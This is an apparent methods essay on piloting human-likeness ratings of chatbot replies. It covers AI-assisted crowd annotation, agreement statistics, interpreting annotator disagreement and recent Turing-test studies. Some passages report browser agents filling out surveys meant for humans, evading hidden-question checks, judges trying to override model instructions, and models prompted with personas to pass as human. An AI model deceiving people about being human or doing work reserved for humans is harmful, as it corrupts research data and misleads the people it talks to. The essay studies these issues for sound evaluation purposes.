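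The best evidence on annotators who ask a chatbot for help comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0 percent of the submissions. Although 68 percent of the workers had used it for at least one submission, 21 people accounted for 64 percent of the cases. About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, so asking only yes/no questions doesn't rule out AI help. Researchers approved 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 with a visible ban on AI. The true rate could be higher, because Sehgal and colleagues didn't see the workers' use of other chatbots, or lower,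 because they picked people who used ChatGPT regularly.

Rates of suspected AI use can be much higher in a single study. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025 that included written answers. They suspected AI use by 8 percent of the participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent of those on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and some of the Mechanical Turk workers who said they had used AI may have been clicking at random. The gap between the platforms is too large for either problem to explain.

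In a small pilot, one annotator who uses AI can affect many of the labels. If each of the 12 annotators in the sampling plan has an 8 percent chance of using AI, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does. That person would give one of the three answers on each of 60 items, and would decide the majority label whenever the other two annotators disagreed.

### Checks that suit a rating task

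Xu and Malkin's most useful signal was that a participant had copied text from the survey and pasted text from elsewhere. People who answer by clicking have nothing to paste, so a rating study can record only the copying. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which asked crowd workers to label online posts, flagged people who selected and copied text. It also banned AI in the instructions, blocked known browser agents (programs that operate web pages by themselves) and put three attention checks in each set of 30 posts. Participants could avoid the copying check by taking a screenshot, and a language model can easily pass an attention check that tells it to select a particular label.

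Speed is a poor guide to whether annotators used AI or worked carelessly. In a survey by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers with relevant experience had noticed AI use in crowdsourced text, and nearly two thirds of those 44 had taken unusually fast work as a sign of it. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The careless workers in Ji and colleagues' study were also slightly slower than the careful ones.

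Some other checks are cheap enough for a pilot:

- **Ask people not to use AI.** Suspected use on Prolific fell from 8 percent to zero when Xu and Malkin did this, but that is only four people, so it could be chance. The request works better on some browser agents. In tests in February 2026, Claude's agent refused all 30 times when the survey asked for human answers, and Perplexity's completed it 7 times out of 30.
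- **Ask afterwards whether they used it, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay.** Nobody on Prolific admitted it, including the people Xu and Malkin suspected. The agents usually did.
- **Add an open question.** Xu and Malkin asked whom people would like to have dinner with. Of 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other participants did.
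- **Show a number that is visible only while the image moves.** In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 99.5 percent of 182 people read it correctly and none of the AI models tested could. Newer models may manage it, and the test can't catch a person who passes it and then consults a chatbot.
- **Compare whole sets of answers.** *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that AI use shows up in patterns across a respondent's answers. A team could have several chatbots judge the same 60 items and look more closely at any annotator who agrees with one of them unusually often.

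Blocking copy and paste is less promising. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29 percent of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends questions that only a program can see, but warns that most advanced agents already filter out suspicious content.

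With only 12 annotators, the simplest solution is to have them work in person or on a video call. One researcher in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey preferred a small in-house group with random checks for this reason. This setup limits who can take part, so a team that plans to recruit annotators online for its main study should also run at least one pilot round online.

### A sequence for the pilot

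1. Write instructions of about a page, with a few borderline examples. Say what to do when unsure about a fact, and explain why the study needs people's own opinions.
2. Give each annotator about eight practice items. Explain mistakes about the rules, but don't correct anyone's impression of whether a reply seems human.
3. Screen people on a few more items that test only the rules, using a pass mark fixed in advance. Pay those who fail for their time.
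4. Run the 60 items. Decide beforehand which checks will exclude an annotator, and report the results both with and without the excluded answers.
5. Interview each annotator for about 15 minutes soon afterwards. Go back to three or four items on which they disagreed with the others, and ask what they noticed and how they understood the question. Ask which parts were tiring and whether they looked anything up.
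6. Revise whatever several people misunderstood. If only one person had trouble, it may be enough to add an example.
7. Test the revision on fresh conversations with new annotators from the same group. People who have seen the old items may remember them, and the team may have fitted its new wording to those items without noticing.

In the last step, the team can randomly assign half of the new annotators to the old instructions and half to the new ones, and give both groups the same conversations. If the new version does better, easier conversations or a different mix of people are then unlikely to be the reason, whereas both were likely explanations in the ABC-Eval pilots. With six annotators in each group, only a large improvement will be distinguishable from chance, so the interviews remain important in this round too.

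## Measuring and interpreting disagreement between annotators

In the Flashback pilot, all three annotators gave the same answer about human-likeness for 79 percent of the human replies but only 48 percent of the model's. Norlund and Stenbom thought this suggested the question could be clearer. The question may well have been unclear, but these percentages are weak evidence of that. Nearly all the human replies passed as human-like, and annotators agree more often when one answer is much more common than the other, even if they read the replies carelessly.

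### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement (A), the share of annotator pairs that gave the same answer. Three annotators form three pairs. If all three annotators agree about a reply, all three pairs agree, and if they split two to one, only one pair does. With three annotators and a yes/no question, percent agreement therefore can't fall below 33 percent.

Percent agreement can be high by chance when annotators favor one label. Suppose two annotators ignore the replies and each answers "human" at random 90 percent of the time. They will both answer "human" for about 81 percent of the replies and "machine" for about 1 percent, so they will agree on about 82 percent.

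Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

chance agreement C = p² + (1 − p)²

kappa = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

Here p is the share of all answers that were "yes". Kappa is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they would by answering at random with the same p. Cohen's kappa, a common version for two annotators, uses each annotator's own share of "yes" answers instead of the pooled share p.

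Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (1 − A) ÷ E, where E = 2p(1 − p) × M ÷ (M − 1)

*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that Krippendorff's alpha differs from the pooled kappa only in the factor M ÷ (M − 1), where M is the total number of answers. Each kind of reply in the Flashback pilot received 360 answers to each question, so the two coefficients would differ by less than 0.003. But alpha is more flexible. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that it can handle missing answers and, on a rating scale, can treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.

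Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different baseline:

G = 2p(1 − p)

AC1 = (A − G) ÷ (1 − G)

Kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises as one answer becomes more common, while AC1's falls. If there are two possible answers, one makes up 90 percent of the ratings, and annotators agree 86 percent of the time, kappa and alpha are both 0.22, but AC1 is 0.83.

According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the statistician Kilem Gwet attributed such low values to kappa's formula for chance agreement. If 95 percent of replies are fine, careful annotators will say so, and kappa's formula will treat most of their agreement as chance. But AC1 can be too high. The annotators who said "human" at random 90 percent of the time would get an AC1 of 0.78.

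Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting it with A, p and at least one alternative. They cite simulations in which AC1 varied less between samples than kappa, but also a warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what researchers are measuring. Researchers often label ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the same labels for AC1, because the two coefficients aren't comparable.

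### Recalculating the Flashback pilot

Norlund and Stenbom did not report any of these coefficients, but their percentages are enough to work out a range for each. The first step is percent agreement. If U is the share of replies on which all three annotators agreed, then

A = U + (1 − U) ÷ 3 = (1 + 2U) ÷ 3

For human-likeness, this gives 0.65 for the model's replies and 0.86 for the human ones.

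The next step is to find p, here the share of individual answers that favoured "human". The majority called 68 percent of the model's replies human-like, and the annotators were unanimous about 48 percent, but the results don't show how many replies were in both groups. If a is the share that all three called human-like, the replies divide as follows:

| Votes for "human" | Share of model replies |
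|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | a |
| 2 of 3 | 0.68 − a |
| 1 of 3 | a − 0.16 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.48 − a |

None of these shares can be negative, so a must be between 0.16 and 0.48. Adding up the votes gives

p = a + ⅔(0.68 − a) + ⅓(a − 0.16) = 0.40 + ⅔a

so p is between 0.51 and 0.72. At 0.51, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or about 0.31. At 0.72, chance agreement is 0.60 and kappa is only 0.14.

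The same steps give the other rows of this table. "Favourable" means human-like for the first question and informative for the second.

| | Percent agreement | Favourable answers | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, model replies | 0.65 | 51–72% | 0.14–0.31 | 0.31–0.42 |
| Human-likeness, human replies | 0.86 | 88–91% | 0.12–0.34 | about 0.83 |
| Informativeness, model replies | 0.68 | 32–64% | 0.26–0.36 | 0.36–0.43 |
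| Informativeness, human replies | 0.83 | 74–86% | 0.29–0.55 | 0.72–0.77 |

The two ranges of kappa for human-likeness are almost identical. Random answers would also have produced a large gap in unanimity. If annotators had said "human" at random for 90 percent of the human replies and 61 percent of the model's, about the middle of the range for each, they would have been unanimous on 73 percent of the human replies and 29 percent of the model's, a wider gap than the real one.

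AC1 still differs greatly between human and model replies. Calculating agreement separately for each answer helps explain why. When one annotator saw no sign of a machine in a human reply, another agreed 92 percent of the time, compared with 66 to 76 percent for the model's replies. When one annotator did see a sign of a machine, another agreed only 19 to 42 percent of the time for human replies, compared with 38 to 65 percent for the model's. Annotators therefore agreed less about which replies showed no sign of a machine when the replies came from the model, but probably agreed more about which ones did.

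So the lower raw agreement on the model's replies doesn't by itself show whether the question was less clear for them or equally clear. The model may have written more borderline replies, which would divide annotators however well the researchers phrased the question. With 120 replies of each kind, kappa also has a margin of error of roughly 0.13 for the model's replies and 0.2 for the human ones, on top of the ranges in the table. A better test would be a randomised comparison of two wordings, like the one described earlier for revised instructions.

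For informativeness, kappa could be noticeably higher for human replies than for the model's, but the ranges overlap, so it could also be lower. On the model's replies, annotators probably agreed somewhat more about informativeness than about human-likeness, which gives some support for revising the human-likeness question rather than the informativeness question. Norlund and Stenbom could replace all these ranges with exact values by publishing the individual answers.

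### When nearly every reply gets the same answer

Current chatbots often get top marks from nearly all annotators, so low kappa values are common. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of emotional support conversations with people's ratings, using a sample of 30. When the chatbot had the user's full history, the ratings matched exactly 70 percent of the time, and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.57. When the chatbot instead searched for relevant earlier conversations, exact agreement rose to 86.7 percent, but kappa fell to 0.19. The researchers attributed this to people giving most of these conversations the highest rating. The same thing happens when comparing two people's ratings.

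In four of the languages studied in *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025), two experienced human annotators each looked for faults in the same 100 chatbot conversations. The French pair agreed on whether there was repetition in 97 percent of conversations and the Chinese pair in 85 percent, yet alpha was almost the same, at 0.39 and 0.40.

The French figures are consistent with both annotators finding one conversation repetitive and only one of them finding three others repetitive. With the same three disagreements, alpha would have been 0.56 if they had agreed on a second repetitive conversation, and about −0.01 if they had agreed on none. When a coefficient depends this much on a single conversation, the four counts (both yes, only the first annotator, only the second, both no) are more useful than the coefficient.

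The annotators also rated how human-like the simulated users in these conversations were, from 1 to 5. Even counting only the lower rating where there were two, 98 percent of the conversations got a 4 or 5. Average alpha was only 0.26, which means that the ratings were a poor guide to which conversations were better than others, not that people had very different opinions of the simulated users.

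Some studies therefore report AC1 alongside kappa. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8 percent of cases, and kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846. Both values correspond to about 88 percent agreement.

AC1 has to be calculated correctly, though. *StagePilot* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates online grooming conversations for prevention training. Six people, working in pairs, judged whether excerpts could plausibly have been written by a human. This table compares the published AC1 values with those given by Gwet's formula.

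| Pair | Excerpts each called human-like | Percent agreement | Published "AC1" | AC1 by Gwet's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100%, 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| C and D | 0%, 100% | 0% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| E and F | 100%, 90% | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

The last two published values match a kappa calculated with pooled answer rates. For A and B, that kappa is undefined, because both said yes to everything and the formula divides zero by zero. A reader who saw only the published coefficients would think A and B had agreed no more often than expected by chance. A team can catch such mistakes by first running its software on a few made-up answers and comparing the output with a result worked out by hand.

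An and colleagues report that 81.6 percent of the dialogues seemed human-like. This average doesn't show that one annotator rejected every excerpt while their partner accepted every one. The two may have understood the question differently, or one of them may have clicked the same answer throughout without judging the excerpts. An agreement coefficient can't show which explanation is right.

### Finding the cause

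Disagreement in a pilot can come from carelessness, unclear instructions, ambiguous replies, or differences in knowledge or taste. Each leaves a somewhat different pattern.

| Cause | Pattern in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One annotator often disagrees with the others, in both directions and even on easy replies | Apply an exclusion rule fixed in advance, and shorten the sessions if answers get worse towards the end |
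| Unclear instructions | Disagreements cluster on one kind of reply, and annotators describe the rule differently | Add a rule and an example, then test them on new replies |
| Ambiguous replies | Different groups of people split on the same replies, and some change their answer when asked again | Keep the replies and report the split, or show more context |
| Knowledge or taste | The same people take the same side repeatedly, and stick to it when asked again | Decide whose knowledge the study needs, recruit a range of people and report differences between groups |

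A good first step is to count how often each annotator is outvoted. On average, each Flashback group split on about 31 of the 60 model replies it judged. If the three members were equally likely to be in the minority, each would be outvoted about ten times, so someone outvoted 20 times would stand out.

An annotator who often disagrees with the others might be careless or just strict. When strict annotators disagree, they mostly answer "machine" where the others answer "human". Someone who clicks "machine" every time would produce the same pattern on that question, so the team should also check how that person rated the informativeness of the misplaced human replies.

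The team can also ask annotators to rate about ten replies again near the end of the session. If two annotators disagree but each gives the same answer both times, they probably differ in knowledge, taste or how they read the question. If their own answers change, the replies may be ambiguous or the annotators may be guessing. Some people will remember their earlier answers, so this test makes annotators look more consistent than they are.

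Reading the replies that annotators disagreed about is often the easiest way to spot unclear instructions. In one published Flashback thread, a 175 cm tall user asks whether they are too short for a particular off-road motorcycle. Someone says no, and the model then asks, "What are you gonna use it for?" The question could lead to better advice, but it contains no information about motorcycles. The guideline didn't say how to treat questions, so two careful annotators could easily disagree about whether this one added information. If many of the disagreements were about replies like this, adding one sentence to the guideline might resolve most of them.

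More instructions won't help annotators agree on a reply that is itself ambiguous. A one-line answer may be a joke or a misunderstanding, and if readers of the original thread can't tell which, disagreement is the correct result. If the researchers cut an earlier message that made the meaning clear, the remedy is to restore it.

Annotators may disagree because they know different things, and how to handle this depends on what the study should measure. Flashback did not allow annotators to look facts up, so differences in their knowledge could affect their answers. Allowing them to do so would reduce this kind of disagreement, but the results would no longer show how a reply strikes an ordinary reader.

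Mendonça and colleagues let their annotators consult outside sources about facts. Alpha for false statements was between 0.74 and 0.84 in the four languages, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for repetition. Access to sources may have helped, but false statements are also easier to define than tiresome repetition.

The researchers interviewed several of the annotators afterwards and concluded that personal opinion explained all of the "few" disagreements. That conclusion seems too strong. The Portuguese annotators disagreed about whether the chatbot was incoherent in 32 of the 100 conversations, which is more than a few. The English pair always agreed on whether the chatbot's text was hard to understand, while the Chinese pair agreed 76 percent of the time. Personal opinion may have contributed to these differences, but so may differences in the conversations or in how each pair understood the instructions.

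People asked to explain an answer are also more likely to defend it as an opinion than to admit that they skipped a message. In interviews after a pilot, it therefore helps to ask annotators what they noticed in a reply before telling them what the others answered. If an annotator says they missed a message, the disagreement came from an error. If they noticed everything and still think the reply sounds human, the disagreement probably came from a difference of opinion.

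### Error to reduce or information to keep

Researchers have traditionally treated most disagreement as error. They assume that each item has a correct label, and either take a majority vote or discard items on which annotators disagree. This makes sense for some questions. If three people look at a photograph of a garden and one misses the bird, the other two are right.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this approach throws away useful information when more than one answer is reasonable. In one of her examples, someone asks whether everything is OK and the other person answers, "I'm just mad at my agent," which annotators can reasonably interpret as yes or no. She also cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20 percent of its data. She prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all hold.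 She urges researchers to publish each annotator's answers, even if only for a small part of the data.

More recent work takes a similar view. James writes that disagreement is not merely noise and that combining labels can erase legitimate differences. *Position* (2026) goes further, stating in its subtitle that every ground truth is a human construction. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that future evaluations should explicitly model the subjectivity of qualities such as empathy.

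A strong argument for the traditional view is still that annotators make mistakes. If a chatbot says it has never been to Paris and later describes its holiday there, an annotator who sees no contradiction has most likely overlooked something. Treating that answer as a valid perspective would make the data worse, and a team could use the same excuse to avoid fixing bad instructions. Plank agrees that some differences are errors, such as slips of attention, and describes distinguishing them from real variation as an important unsolved challenge.

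Whether a chatbot pilot should resolve disagreements between annotators depends on what the team wants to know. If it wants to know whether replies seem human, it is measuring readers' impressions, and a reply that convinces half of the readers has a different result from one that convinces all of them. Most disagreements about whether replies contain contradictions are worth resolving. The Flashback question about signs of a machine included both kinds of judgement.

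Discarding replies on which annotators disagree is a poor solution for either kind of question. In the Flashback pilot, it would have removed about 62 of the model's 120 replies but only 25 of the human ones. The share of the remaining model replies rated human-like could be anywhere from 33 to 100 percent, compared with 68 percent before filtering.

### What majority labels hide

Three annotators judge whether a person wrote each reply from two hypothetical chatbots. For chatbot A, two of the three say yes to every reply. For chatbot B, all three say yes to two thirds of the replies and no to the rest. Both chatbots get two thirds of the individual yes votes, but by majority label A scores 100 percent and B scores 67 percent.

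The two chatbots also need different improvements. B's developers can look for the faults that make its bad replies recognisable as a chatbot's. A may have a style that one kind of reader always recognises, but its developers would have no reason to look into this because its score is perfect.

In the Flashback study, a majority of the three annotators considered 68 percent of the model's 120 replies human-like, but between 24 and 62 of those replies passed by only two votes to one. If the study had required all three annotators to see no sign of a machine, the model would have scored between 16 and 48 percent, and the human replies between 74 and 79 percent.

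The majority label is an especially poor guide to how individual annotators rated informativeness. The model scored 48 percent, but anywhere from 32 to 64 percent of individual answers could have been favourable. A team can avoid this uncertainty by reporting, for each question and each kind of reply, how many replies received three, two, one and no favourable votes. Readers can calculate every measure in this section from these four numbers.

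### What is lost when annotators agree on a score

In some studies, annotators agree on a single answer together instead of taking a majority vote. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, tested a customer service chatbot that tries to collect market information from users. Six people reviewed ten dialogues, discussed how naturally the chatbot's questions fitted into the conversation, and gave each dialogue one joint score from 1 to 5. The researchers chose this method to reduce individual subjectivity and encourage consensus.

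Discussion can correct mistakes, for example when one person points out a message that the others missed. But when six people agree on a joint score, they provide one judgement of each dialogue, not six independent ones. If three of them would have given a 5 and three a 3, they might settle on 4, and the result would look the same as if all six had chosen 4. The most confident or senior person may also have more influence on the score.

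Huang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 and an alpha of 0.69, but these measure agreement between the human scores and a language model's. They give no figure for agreement among the six people, and readers cannot calculate one from the joint scores alone. We therefore cannot tell whether another six people would have given similar scores, or whether the language model matched a widely shared opinion or only this group's.

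A team can still benefit from discussion if it collects independent answers first. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, two annotators judged each sample separately before resolving their differences, and the study reports how well they agreed before the discussion. In some samples, one annotator gave the same answer to everything, which makes Cohen's kappa zero however often the other annotator agrees. The study therefore also reports percent agreement and AC1.

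In a chatbot pilot, the team should save the independent answers permanently and record any changes separately, with a reason for each. An annotator who overlooked part of the context can correct their answer. One who still thinks a reply sounds like a machine should keep that answer, even if the other two have good arguments for the opposite view.

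## What human-likeness judgements show

A human-likeness judgement shows only whether particular annotators, given a particular question and amount of time, noticed signs of a machine. In the Flashback pilot, the majority of annotators saw no such signs in 68 percent of the model's replies. They could still tell the model's replies from human ones to some extent. Their majority label was right for 95 percent of the human replies and 32 percent of the model's, or about 64 percent of all 240, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

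A good human-likeness score needs to be backed by separate evidence before concluding that a chatbot writes well, understands the conversation or gives useful answers. Recent experiments show that human-likeness can rise or fall without a matching change in these qualities.

### Jones and Bergen's Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both trying to pass as the human, and then says which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 such games in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each game lasted up to five minutes, and the judge chatted with both partners at once on a split screen. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific. Everyone played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human.

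The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. A short prompt told the language models that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human. It also gave them background, such as recent news. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 played some games with a longer prompt, which told them to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

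| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who couldn't tell their partners apart would pick the machine as the human about half the time. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that judges did better than this against a weak machine, and they did, picking ELIZA in only 23 percent of its games. If every judge either recognised ELIZA or guessed, that rate would mean that they guessed in almost half of its games. But the reasons they gave suggest that some picked ELIZA because of how they expected an AI to behave, including one judge who thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

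With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human, over the real person, in 73 percent of games. Strictly speaking, this doesn't make it indistinguishable from people, because the judges noticed a difference between their partners and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing every verdict would have identified the machine 73 percent of the time.

This 73 percent is not comparable with Flashback-GPT's 68 percent, because Jones and Bergen's judges had to choose between a person and a machine, while the Flashback annotators could pass both. If the Flashback majority labels had been used to choose between a random model reply and a random human one, with a coin toss whenever both passed or both failed, the model's reply would have been chosen as the human one only about 37 percent of the time.

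### What the persona prompt changed

GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with and without the persona, so the 37-point difference in its win rate must come from how it behaved. Without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA among students or Prolific workers, even though both understand conversation better than that 1960s program does. The win rate in this game is therefore a poor measure of understanding.

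Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine the models' success. Without one, a model would fail for trivial reasons, such as saying that it is an AI, and developers could in principle train the prompted behaviour into it. They add that simple tricks can't fully explain this success, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the people it competes against.

The result is convincing evidence of what the models can do when somebody wants them to pass as human, but much weaker evidence about a chatbot with ordinary settings. Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two models that had performed best in exploratory trials of five prompts and seven models. They then tested them in new games, so luck in the selection didn't inflate the 73 percent, but that figure is still closer to a best case than to an average.

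To learn how human-like ordinary users find its chatbot, a team should keep the prompt those users get. To learn whether somebody could use the model to impersonate people, it can try several personas in the pilot, then test the best one on fresh conversations with new annotators.

### What judges took for signs of a person

Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing imagined. The reasons judges gave for their verdicts most often concerned linguistic style (27 percent), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23 percent).

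Judges were right more often when they cited how directly a partner handled questions, or its lack of knowledge, than when they gave these popular reasons. One judge wrote, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." In UC San Diego Today's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, rather than by displaying their knowledge.

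Complete answers to obscure questions are therefore another kind of reply that annotators may find informative but not human-like.

The judges who sent strange messages, such as random keystrokes, or tried to override the model's instructions were the most accurate. Jones and Bergen couldn't tell whether these tricks worked or whether skilled judges happened to use them. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies, perhaps because the models' training data describe these subjects so often. Annotators who read finished replies can't try these strategies, so a static pilot doesn't show whether a suspicious person could expose the chatbot.

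### Newer models and the meaning of a pass

Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 15-minute chats and 205 other Prolific workers. GPT-5 with the persona won 59 percent of 150 games, Llama 3.1 won 56 percent of 151 and ELIZA won 17 percent of 95. This doesn't show that GPT-5 imitates people less well than GPT-4.5, because the chats were longer, the participants were different, and the persona had worked well for GPT-4.5. Llama's win rate among Prolific workers also fell, though that could be due to chance.

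Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, since models are trained on less of it and everyday Finnish differs a lot from formal Finnish. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in 36 games. They asked the model to propose its own prompt, which described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who was used to typing quickly on a phone, and told it to match the length of the human's answers. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

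The model met Segersven and Henttonen's preregistered criterion for passing because the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. But this criterion is easier to meet in a small study. With 33 decided verdicts, the judges' true accuracy would have had to be about 75 percent for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference from chance.

The problem would be even worse in a tiny pilot. Suppose judges can identify a chatbot 80 percent of the time, and a team runs ten games. A significant result at the 5 percent level requires at least nine correct verdicts, so the chatbot would "pass" about 62 percent of such tests.

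A team that wants to claim that people can't tell its chatbot from a human should first set a range around 50 percent accuracy that it considers close enough to guessing. It can make the claim if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the judges' accuracy falls inside that range. If judges are guessing, the team needs about 210 independent games for an 80 percent chance of meeting that condition with a range of 40 to 60 percent, and about 860 with a range of 45 to 55 percent.

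The Finnish study shows more about how judges went wrong. After each question, judges chose the partner they thought was human and gave a reason. In 23 rounds they treated colloquial language as a sign of a person, and only two of those choices were correct, while 15 were wrong and six undecided. In one example from Segersven and Henttonen, the judge chose a respondent because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form roughly equivalent to "gonna". If colloquial language had been useless as a clue, right and wrong choices would have been about equally common. Instead, it was more often a sign of the model, which judges missed because they assumed a language model couldn't write that way.

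Other recent tests have changed the format. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another, and some models still passed for humans at times. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. The language tasks were conversation, word association and image captioning.

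### Differences that annotators miss

When annotators can't tell a chatbot's replies from a person's, the replies may be alike, or the annotators may have missed a difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found a way to separate these explanations. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories that involved elements such as irony, deception and misunderstanding. Across two series of studies, 3,824 human judges saw one answer from a person and one from a model about the same story, and had to pick out either the human's answer or the AI's.

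Zhao and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy as d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as judges get better. When judges looked for the AI's answer, d′ was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5. When they looked for the human's answer, it was 1.10 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-5. A d′ of 0.27 means the judges were correct about 55 to 58 percent of the time, depending on which version of the formula the researchers used.

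Yet a simple statistical classifier, using features such as length, typos and punctuation, still identified the source of the answers with 92.5 percent accuracy for GPT-5, compared with 98.3 percent for GPT-4. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's, and judges used this clue. GPT-5's answers differed much less in length, and judges made little use of the remaining clues, such as denser punctuation and fewer typos. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled answers, but GPT-5 also did far better than people when it acted as the judge (d′ of about 2), so the answers did contain detectable clues.

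Finding the AI's answer in a pair is logically the same task as finding the person's, since identifying one identifies the other, but people were better at finding the AI's. A pilot that asks raters for signs of a machine, as the Flashback pilot did, may therefore get different results from one that asks which reply a person wrote.

A pilot team can run a crude version of the classifier test in an afternoon by counting the characters, punctuation marks and typos in each reply and checking whether any of these counts separates the chatbot's replies from the human ones. If punctuation alone identifies most of the chatbot's replies but annotators still judge them human, the replies differ from human ones in a way they didn't notice. The annotators might do much better if told what to look for.

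### Why human replies are not a ceiling

Before GPT-4.5 beat people at seeming human, *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar result for an early Microsoft chatbot. Crowd workers compared two replies to each of 2,000 Reddit messages. Three workers judged each pair, choosing the reply more likely to have come from a human than from a chatbot, or neither.

One version of DialoGPT wrote 16 candidate replies to each message. A second model estimated how probable the message was given each candidate, and the program kept the candidate with the highest estimate. This works against bland replies such as "I don't know", which could follow almost any message and so give little hint of what came before. Workers preferred this version's replies in 49.6 percent of judgements and the human replies in 46.4 percent.

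The published p-value for this difference, 0.0094, comes from treating all 6,000 judgements as independent. But three workers looking at the same pair will tend to agree, so the chatbot's lead is less certain than it looks. If their judgements correlated at 0.3, the p-value would be about 0.04, and at 0.5 it would be about 0.07.

The paper's text also contradicts its significance table. According to the appendix, the plain version of DialoGPT, which didn't choose among candidates in this way, did not differ significantly from people. In the table, only the difference in relevance is not significant (p = 0.055). People won on human-likeness by 50.4 to 45.3 percent (p = 0.0001) and on informativeness by 50.7 to 45.4 percent. Allowing for correlated judgements wouldn't change either of these two results.

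Zhang and colleagues suggest that real replies sometimes lost because they were erratic, idiosyncratic or based on internet memes that the workers didn't know. One worker complained that the meme "I was today years old when I realized this" didn't seem human. The comparison also favoured the chatbot because its program could choose among 16 attempts, while the human reply was whatever one Reddit user had written.

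Annotators can only compare a reply with their own idea of how people write, and real people often write differently. Jones and Bergen give a similar explanation for GPT-4.5's success. They add that the human players might have done equally well if told to act as an introverted 19-year-old who used slang.

The human score is a reference point that shows how annotators judge genuine replies. In the Flashback pilot, annotators saw signs of a machine in 5 percent of the replies written by people. A chatbot that scored 98 percent there would have matched the annotators' expectations better than real forum users did, but it would not be more human than they are.

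### Whether experience helps

Studies disagree about whether people who know AI well are better at recognising it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, had 397 people listen to recorded dialogues in an online game and decide whether one of the speakers was human. Those most familiar with AI were right 78.8 percent of the time, and those least familiar 64.2 percent. But Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and either knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent users were better at finding GPT-5's answer, but not at finding the human's answer or at either task with GPT-4.

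Regular users may have learned what a chatbot's normal output looks or sounds like, which would help them less when a persona prompt has changed its style. None of these studies tested this explanation. Familiarity doesn't protect people from every mistake, though. Of the 66 people who registered for the Finnish study, 83 percent used language models at least monthly, but many of the judges believed that colloquial Finnish must come from a person.

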